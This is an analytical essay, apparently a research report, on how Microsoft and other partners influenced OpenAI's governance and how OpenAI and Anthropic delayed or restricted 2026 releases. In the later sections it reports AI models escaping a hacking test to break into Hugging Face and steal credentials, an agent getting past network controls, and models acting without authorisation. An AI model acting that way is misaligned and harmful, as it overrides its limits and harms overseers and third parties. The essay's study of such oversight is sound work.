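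GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the exhibits, describes them as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims. Microsoft was a defendant, so its executives' messages are public, while those of OpenAI's other investors mostly are not.

### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, OpenAI directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive. They had relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

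Microsoft learned of the decision on Friday, when Murati phoned Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon Pacific time. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned from the company hours later, and several researchers followed him. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of the two men phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

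By Saturday evening, Microsoft had the papers ready to create Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), a subsidiary for Altman and anyone who came with him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

Altman spent Sunday negotiating his return, but that evening the directors chose another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Murati told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Later that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and members of his team. Microsoft had calculated that hiring all of OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested OpenAI shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role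 In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion.

On Monday, employees were signing a letter to the directors, threatening to leave en masse for Microsoft's new subsidiary. More than 750 people, almost the entire staff, eventually signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. On Tuesday, Altman and the directors agreed on a new board, and OpenAI announced that he would return.

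### Microsoft's part and the employees' part

Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI, but that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called Nadella "instrumental" in Altman's return.

Nadella sounds more forceful in a text from Altman than in his own testimony. During the negotiations, Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board proposal D'Angelo was working on, and that they had told him to start preparing for "plan b". This is Altman's account, and he had good reason to make Nadella's support sound firm while Murati was deciding whom to back. The text also doesn't contradict Nadella's denial. Nadella could tell a director that a proposal wouldn't work without demanding anything, because the directors already knew what Microsoft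 would do if the talks failed.

Two of the directors have explained under oath why they gave in. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Toner said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. The offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more power to insist on his return. Sutskever testified that he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he described his change of side as a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. Their testimony suggests that at least these two directors cared a great deal about employees leaving, although Murati had told Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits".

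Toner's explanation makes sense given how OpenAI paid its staff. Suppose an engineer was due to receive $3 million in OpenAI shares over the next two years. If she resigned in protest and joined an ordinary start-up, she would lose them. If Microsoft matched them, she could leave without losing money, so the directors had to take a threat to resign seriously. They could also see that Altman would have money, computers and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology at Microsoft, so dismissing him would no longer keep him from building AGI.

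However, employees were already threatening to resign on Friday night, before Microsoft made its offer. Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, organised the petition, according to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*, a news summary. Employees also had other places to go. Nadella said he made the offer partly to keep them from starting a separate company or joining a rival, and Murati worried about losing researchers to Google or to Musk. If Microsoft had stayed neutral, many would probably still have left.

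Hoffman (2026), in *M&A has become unrecognizable*, gives Microsoft too much credit in writing that it blocked Altman's dismissal by threatening to hire everyone. The offer would have had little effect if the staff had wanted to stay under Shear, whereas a revolt without it might still have succeeded, though more slowly and with more resignations. Given Toner's testimony, Bloomberg gives Microsoft too little credit when it attributes Altman's return to the employees' protests and leaves the company out.

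Other investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also wanted Altman back. Thrive was arranging to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale. Many employees were expecting a large payment from it, so they had a financial reason to support Altman besides loyalty or agreement with his plans. The effect of the investors' own lobbying is harder to judge, because far fewer of their messages have become public.

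### Microsoft's comments on the new directors

Altman consulted Microsoft's executives by text message while he negotiated who would sit on the new board. In January 2026, the court released the messages with most of the candidates' names blacked out. A version with many of the names restored came out during Nadella's testimony in May, and GeekWire compared the two.

| Candidate | Background | Microsoft's response | Outcome |
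|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google's cloud business | Nadella and Scott opposed her | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott and Nadella liked the idea | Did not join |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him too risky | Joined in November 2023 |
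| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |

GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, said the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both statements are consistent with the messages. In them, Altman asks Microsoft for its views and, at the end, whether its executives could "live with" the result. Altman needed Microsoft's continued support, so he had reason to drop any candidate it strongly opposed, even though no contract required him to.

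Summers's appointment to the board shows a limit to this power. Smith called Summers mercurial, but Altman said he would accept him to save the company. Nadella then asked to speak to Summers, who still joined. Microsoft could apparently keep out people with ties to its competitors, but it could not turn away everyone it had doubts about when the alternative was no agreement.

Nadella said he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to Google and Amazon. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested had a background in AI safety, he replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. That was a reasonable concern for an investor with $13 billion at stake, but Sutskever had complained in his report about Altman's effect on safe development, among other things.

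Nobody in the published messages asks OpenAI to launch or delay a model. But under guidelines OpenAI published the following month, its directors could reverse the executives' decision to release one. Microsoft helped choose those directors, which gave it some indirect and lasting influence over release decisions. It could not tell the new directors how to vote, and Summers, Taylor and D'Angelo did not work for it. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk and worked at several of his companies, testified that after Nadella's involvement the non-profit's set of safeguards seemed to have "lost its teeth". Her ties to Musk mean she is not an impartial witness, but two of the directors most willing to confront Altman had left the board.

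### The observer seat

The crisis also led to a modest formal role for Microsoft. OpenAI announced on 29 November 2023 that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its board. If Microsoft had already had an observer, Nadella might not have been surprised on 17 November.

Microsoft gave up its board observer seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States and the United Kingdom were then examining the partnership, so Microsoft probably also wanted to look less influential. It lost little by leaving. Nadella had shown in November 2023 that he could reach OpenAI's chief executive by text within minutes, and the commercial agreements gave Microsoft much of the information an observer would have heard. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft also had the right to place 20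 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees.

### Money with conditions attached

Funders can influence a developer before they pay. In 2022, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes Murati wrote at the time. She testified that Altman had called the target important for securing Microsoft's continued investment, and he had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach it to justify investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its work for business customers. In a document that September, Murati complained that Altman's attitude was "it didn't matter how we got to this number".

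A revenue target can push a company to release products early. If Larkspur, the imaginary developer, has earned $70 million by September and must show its partner Bexley $100 million by December, it will find it very hard to postpone a new model that would bring in $30 million, even if Bexley never mentions the model. However, Murati's account doesn't identify any model that OpenAI launched sooner because of Microsoft's target, and it is third-hand, coming from her notes of what Altman said about Nadella and Scott. Murati also testified that Altman was not always truthful, so he may have exaggerated Microsoft's demand to make his staff work harder.

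Microsoft's influence on timing is easier to see in an exchange from January 2023. Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella wanted it "sooner". Legal issues delayed the paid subscription slightly, to 1 February. Altman had invited his main investor to help choose the date, but Nadella's answer doesn't seem to have changed it, and the launch only added a payment plan to a chatbot already in public use.

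Under terms announced in spring 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank made part of its funding for OpenAI conditional on OpenAI converting its for-profit arm into a more conventional company by the end of the year. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank could cut the $40 billion round to $20 billion.

That deadline strengthened Microsoft's position. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had put in 85%, so it could block any of them on its own. The memo also supports the statement in Dario Amodei's notes that the 2019 deal let Microsoft block mergers. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that these approval rights covered the 2025 conversion, although Microsoft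 had "zero voting rights" on the board.

OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's signature before the deadline to get all of SoftBank's money. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation presumably helped Microsoft because it was exchanging a claim on future profits for shares. For example, a claim worth $50 billion would convert into 28% of a company worth $177 billion, but only 14% of one worth $353 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI settled on 32.5%, before dilution.

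SoftBank's condition and Microsoft's approval right both concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, and neither gave its holder a say in whether a model was ready. But the agreement Microsoft signed in October 2025 also extended its licence to models built after AGI. OpenAI may have conceded that partly to get the restructuring approved before the deadline. If so, pressure over corporate structure helped Microsoft get the right to deploy OpenAI's most advanced models for years after the deadline.

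Under a $50 billion investment in OpenAI announced in February 2026, Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion when certain conditions were met. Press reports described those conditions as a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI. By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full amount and held about 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a Financial Times report. OpenAI had not listed its shares or announced AGI by then, so Amazon must have waived the conditions or agreed to others, unless the press reports described them wrongly.

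Either reported condition could have affected OpenAI's behavior. A listing requirement would have pushed it to put its accounts and governance in order by a certain date. A condition tied to AGI would have rewarded it for building a very capable model, or at least for claiming to have built one, but OpenAI could have met that condition without releasing the model. The deal's most direct commercial effect was on sales channels, since OpenAI also planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud.

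### Computing power and the threat of a lawsuit

A shortage of computing power limits a release even when nobody intends it to. In early 2023, ChatGPT was at its capacity of 6 million daily users, and Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft, then OpenAI's only major supplier of computing power, could influence how many people used a new product in its first months by deciding how quickly to add machines, whatever OpenAI thought about safety.

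Microsoft was itself short of machines. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the company could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and that supporting OpenAI meant diverting scarce machines from Microsoft's own AI teams. A supplier with a shortage can slow a developer down just by meeting its own needs, and the developer may be unable to tell this from deliberate pressure. However, the CMA found that Microsoft had used OpenAI's dependence in a way that affected its commercial plans.

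By 2026 OpenAI had other suppliers and was in a dispute with Microsoft over whether selling products on Amazon's cloud would breach Azure's exclusivity. Microsoft reportedly considered suing.

Microsoft's threat to sue could have worked without a trial. If a court had ordered OpenAI to keep the disputed products off Amazon's cloud during the case, OpenAI might have lost months of sales there. OpenAI was also preparing to file for a stock market listing, and a lawsuit from its largest shareholder would have alarmed investors. But a long fight would have reduced the value of Microsoft's own stake. Microsoft would also have had to defend an exclusive deal in public when regulators in several countries had already questioned its hold over OpenAI.

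The two companies settled the dispute in April 2026 with an agreement in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a licence and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue. So if Microsoft did threaten to sue, the threat didn't preserve its exclusivity, though it may have won Microsoft better terms. The dispute was about where OpenAI could sell products it had already decided to launch. No report suggests that Microsoft objected to the products on safety grounds.

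### Microsoft's fear of dependence

OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computers and money, but Microsoft was also coming to rely on OpenAI for its most important new technology. According to GeekWire, Nadella warned colleagues in an April 2022 email, as Microsoft prepared to invest up to $10 billion more, that Microsoft could become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer. Microsoft then sold the system to IBM's competitors and came to dominate the industry.

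At the trial, Nadella said Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and called the investment a one-way door. Once Microsoft had given its scarce machines to OpenAI, it could not easily rebuild the research teams that had gone without them. He therefore insisted on a licence to OpenAI's technology and on keeping enough expertise within Microsoft to use it.

This dependence helps to explain Microsoft's behaviour in November 2023. If OpenAI's staff had left for Google, Microsoft would have kept a licence to models that nobody was improving. Nadella spent part of that weekend assuring customers that their services would continue. Shortly afterwards, he told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer presented this as a boast of control. Nadella said he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft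 could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. That is plausible, since he was trying to reassure customers, but Microsoft also set aside $25 billion to keep the staff, which suggests it was less confident than he sounded.

Microsoft has since developed more models of its own. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* argues that it gave up its exclusive licence voluntarily, and could only have done so because it had alternatives. That is probably overstated, because OpenAI's deal with Amazon had already put the exclusivity in dispute. But a partner with its own models can be firmer with a developer, because it can threaten to switch and loses less if the developer refuses its demands.

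### What makes the pressure strong or weak

A developer that can buy computing elsewhere has some leverage over its partner. Before their partnership deepened, Microsoft refused a request from OpenAI, with little effect. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided the deal would lose too much money, and OpenAI took the project to Google. The following January, Scott worried that if Microsoft refused to expand its support, OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure.

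OpenAI was much less able to refuse Microsoft between 2019 and early 2025, when it bought nearly all its computing from Microsoft, needed far more each year, and had little revenue to pay for it. That changed quickly once Microsoft gave it more freedom to buy elsewhere. Six days after the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon. Its revenue had also grown, from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now had several. Each new supplier makes it easier for OpenAI to refuse any one of them.

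A developer's need for cash can become urgent again, however, because the contracts that free it from one supplier also commit it to large payments. OpenAI promised Microsoft $250 billion in the same deal that let it buy from other suppliers. If investors lost interest in AI for a year, a partner offering $20 billion could ask for much more than when other funders were competing to invest. SoftBank's condition was effective because it had a deadline. Without one, OpenAI could have looked for other money while it negotiated.

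A partner can use staff as leverage only when the staff want the same outcome. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's employees was powerful because most of them already wanted Altman back. Suppose Bexley wanted Larkspur to release a model that Larkspur's own researchers considered dangerous. Offering to hire those researchers would not help Bexley, since they could refuse and threaten to resign if the release went ahead. Their threat would be credible even without a backer, because several developers compete for good researchers.

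Pressure also takes time, and a release can happen in an afternoon. Microsoft had at most fifteen minutes' warning of Altman's dismissal, but it could still help reverse the decision over the next five days because a board can reappoint a chief executive. If Bexley learned on Friday that Larkspur was about to put a model on its own website, it might persuade Larkspur to take the model down by Tuesday. If Larkspur had published the weights instead, thousands of people could have downloaded them by Tuesday, and pressure from Bexley would not get those copies back.

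## Who decided on the delays and cancellations of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or paused training in 2026, and both presented these decisions as their own. OpenAI's two main statements about delaying GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, mention no investor or cloud company. A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent has the clearest power to stop an OpenAI release, and by May 2026 it had formally asked for two delays.

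### Who signs off a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets out the basic procedure. The company adopted the policy in 2023 and made its last revision before Astra's release in April 2025. An internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards for each model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2024) said more bluntly of an earlier version that company leadership "makes the final decisions".

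The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same name as Microsoft's policy. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it must record why it considers a released model's risks acceptable. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says the company faces penalties under California law if it breaks the framework, but considers it narrower and weaker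 than the Preparedness Framework. So OpenAI's stricter rules are mostly ones it set for itself and can rewrite.

### What the attorneys general secured

The safety committee has a firmer legal basis than either framework. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's non-profit parent is incorporated in Delaware and holds assets in California. OpenAI therefore negotiated with both states' attorneys general before it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these undertakings:

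- On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit. A contract between the two entities gives it "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.
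- The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but may observe all its board and committee meetings.

Delaware obtained matching commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The state's attorney general acts for the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

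Together, the framework and the undertakings produce this order of authority over a release:

1. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation.
2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it.
3. The safety committee can halt a release that leadership has approved.
4. The non-profit's board appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
5. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco if it breaks the memorandum.

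Microsoft, the largest outside investor, is not on this list. If a delay would cost Microsoft $500 million in sales, OpenAI's directors must ignore that loss when they decide whether the model is safe. They could still listen to a Microsoft engineer who had found a flaw. Both states' documents give the non-profit the "sole" power to appoint directors but don't use that word for its power to remove them, so other stockholders may have some part in removals.

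The undertakings are also evidence against a secret duty to release models. OpenAI signed the California memorandum on 27 October 2025, one day before it announced its new agreement with Microsoft. If that agreement had required OpenAI to launch finished models, it would have conflicted with OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general that a committee could forbid a launch. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have noticed the conflict, though they could have resolved it by making the duty to Microsoft subject to the committee's approval.

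The committee has less power over a model that Microsoft already runs. Its authority covers OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee halts a model before launch, Microsoft's customers probably won't get it, because Microsoft's licence appears to cover only commercial models. After launch, the committee could make OpenAI withdraw the model from ChatGPT, but nothing in the published undertakings extends that power to Microsoft's own copies.

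The strength of the approval right is also unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates it, and Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders don't know what OpenAI counts as a matter of "safety and security". OpenAI may need the committee's approval before it releases each major model, or the committee may only be able to intervene when it sees a problem. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not mention needing the attorney general's consent.

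### Who signs off a model at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. An earlier version committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped that commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

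The policy therefore gives Anthropic's managers more discretion to continue. The board, which has a safety and risk committee, can stop a launch, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the directors. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so it had no charity restructuring that would have let an attorney general demand undertakings like OpenAI's.

This difference affects who could enforce a promise to delay a release. California could sue OpenAI under a signed agreement if the company ignored its safety committee, while Anthropic's board would be the main body able to correct managers who ignored that company's own policy.

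### The delays the safety committee requested

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified at Musk's trial on 12 May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

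Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective, since the trial was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. But he was under oath, and OpenAI's staff could easily have contradicted a false claim about two formal requests. His reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee normally examines a model before release, so its approval right may be more than an emergency power.

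His testimony, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, does not identify the models or specify how long they were delayed. It also does not specify whether the committee made the requests before or after the restructuring, or whether Microsoft knew about them. A partner expecting to sell one of those models might have heard only that the launch date had changed.

The committee's independence has practical limits. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The undertakings required a second such director by late October. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are OpenAI customers.

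The committee also depends on OpenAI's safety staff for test results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. If the report was right, the committee would have found it harder to get an expert second opinion on a model that OpenAI's managers wanted to release.

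### The evaluation that OpenAI did not stop

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had believed the test environment was closed. The models stole Hugging Face credentials and copied several of the company's private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene before the attack. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the break-in.

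Lower-level staff seem to have made these decisions without involving the safety committee, though it is unclear from the public record whether anyone informed the committee. The committee has authority over model development as well as release, so it could probably have intervened if it had known. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

The attack led 15 states to demand explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement misleadingly says that OpenAI had "released" the model, which escaped during an internal test. The coalition asked for transparency and accountability, but in the published part of its statement it did not claim any power to approve OpenAI's next release.

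### The pauses and limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was preparing to release Astra when the attack happened. Astra took no part in it, but OpenAI slowed work on its most advanced models anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what it paused:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted them one by one as they met new controls.
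- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.
- It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI said the pauses were its own choice, made so that its safeguards could catch up with its models. It said it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework, so the framework alone doesn't explain the decision. OpenAI didn't say in the statement which executives made the choice or whether the safety committee required it.

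On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework then applied more directly, because it requires strong safeguards for a Critical model even in the laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release. Testers invited in this way gain information and can object, but they cannot veto the release.

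On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests written to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, compared with none for Astra.

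These results support a release with precautions, though a refusal rate of 91.5% means the model failed to refuse about one hostile request in twelve. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch those requests. It also restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access later to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restriction would also prevent some legitimate security work.

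Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had no written standard for releasing a Critical model. The Preparedness Framework left out safeguards for such models because OpenAI intended to add them before it built one. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it still had not added the safeguards when it designated Astra as Critical. During the delay, OpenAI was therefore deciding which safeguards would be enough for a model it wanted to release. Waiting for a new document would not in itself have made Astra safer, but a standard is harder to adjust to suit a launch date if it is written in advance.

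OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted OpenAI's promise that Astra would reach ChatGPT's paying users, its API and Amazon's cloud "over the coming days". OpenAI's launch page also listed Microsoft's Azure. Cloud companies need time to prepare a new model for their customers, so Amazon and Microsoft almost certainly knew roughly when to expect it, but that doesn't mean they saw the safety results or had any say in the date.

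### The release that OpenAI shelved

Later the same month, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026). In internal tests, the model sometimes did things its users had not authorised. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for its restraint in this respect, and that model's release had depended on it.

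OpenAI was already being more cautious after another incident. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network controls on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

OpenAI has since confirmed that it held GPT-6.1 Astra back. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives Astra as an example of a model that needed "more time to meet our safety standards". This suggests a postponement, whereas "shelved" could mean that OpenAI had abandoned the model.

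The November post also describes safety reviews at three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass each review to move to the next stage. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the non-profit's safety committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether either body examined GPT-6.1 Astra or managers stopped it first.

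This case could also test the limits of Microsoft's licence, which probably excludes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to sell and changed its mind only weeks before launch. Microsoft could argue that a nearly finished product is not an internal model, and OpenAI could reply that a model becomes commercial only when it goes on sale. No such dispute has become public. If Microsoft already had a copy, OpenAI's decision would have fully protected the public only if Microsoft also agreed, or was obliged, not to use it.

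### Anthropic's restrictions and pause

Anthropic limited a release before OpenAI did, restricting access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's gradual launch to this decision. It also reported that Mythos had attracted regulators' attention, and that the Pentagon confirmed its ban on the model on the day Astra launched.

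The Pentagon decided only what its own users could have, as a cloud company does when it refuses to carry a model. Anthropic could still supply Mythos to other organisations.

Anthropic kept the same kind of restriction on Mythos 5.2 in November, although its partners had a commercial interest in selling the model to more customers. If they pressed for wider sales, Anthropic did not agree.

Anthropic also slowed its training over the summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It disclosed the access on 30 July. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than the general pause in development that its scaling policy once promised, and they affected future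 models more than any finished one.

### What is known about each decision

| Decision | Who decided | Rule | Outside pressure or testing | What the record does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI delays before May 2026 | The safety committee asked, and OpenAI apparently complied | The committee's power over releases | None known | Which models, how long they waited, and whether Microsoft knew why |
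| Restricted access to Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Unclear | Scrutiny by regulators and a Pentagon ban | Whether cloud partners wanted wider sales |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July to August | OpenAI | Partly its Preparedness Framework | The Hugging Face attack and demands from 15 states | Whether the safety committee ordered them, and what OpenAI told its suppliers |
| Delay and cyber limits for Astra, August to September | OpenAI | The Critical threshold | OpenAI invited government and independent testers | The committee's part, and whether partners saw the results |
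| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Anthropic | Unclear | Its models' break-ins during tests | Which body approved it, and whether Amazon or Google knew |
| OpenAI's pause after 20 September | OpenAI | Unclear | An agent's escape from network controls | Who gave the order, and how partners reacted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | OpenAI | Its safety standards | None known | Who made the decision, and whether Microsoft had a copy or a claim to one |

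### How much the partners' absence proves

Companies rarely publish their conversations with suppliers and investors, so a partner's absence from an announcement is weak evidence that it had no part in the decision. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI consulted Microsoft about delaying Astra, and a 10% chance that it would mention doing so if it had. Its silence would lower the chance that it consulted Microsoft only to about 47%.

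An open quarrel would be harder to hide, because more people would know about it and some would have reasons to talk. If the press reported half of all such quarrels, the same silence would lower the chance that one had occurred from one in two to one in three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the record is better evidence against an open quarrel over Astra than against a quiet phone call.

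Partners probably noticed some of the pauses even if nobody told them, because a cloud company can usually see when a large customer's machines stand idle. OpenAI's new safeguards also require more machines, which it may have to request from a partner. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

Most of these cases also provide little evidence about whether a partner holds a veto, because a partner has no reason to veto a release that the developer has already decided to delay. The delays are better evidence about whether a partner can compel a release. A partner entitled to GPT-6.1 Astra in October would have lost something valuable when OpenAI held it back, and no such partner has publicly complained or sued.

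The launch of the original Astra is a better test of a veto, because OpenAI wanted to release a model it had rated as Critical. It did so two days after announcing the rating. Any partner with a right to block the launch either agreed to it or chose not to use that right.

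## Would a partner's veto make releases safer?

A partner's veto would make releases safer if the partner used it to stop dangerous models and let safe ones through. Most partners have weak financial reasons to do that. A partner that only owns shares gains from the same releases as the developer, and a partner that sells its own AI models can profit from blocking a safe model that competes with them. Larkspur and Bexley, the imaginary developer and partner, could reduce these problems by letting an independent body settle their disputes, though most of the protection would then come from that body.

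### The case for a veto

Microsoft, Amazon and Google train and run AI models themselves, so they can read another company's test results critically, which well-meaning outsiders often can't do. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, studies companies that hand control to people with no financial stake, as Anthropic did with its trust. He warns that such people may allow a dangerous product because they underestimate its risks, or block a harmless one because they wrongly distrust the founders' advice. Weiss thinks directors appointed by investors also know much less than founders, but he is writing about individual board members. A partner could assign a whole team of engineers to examine a model.

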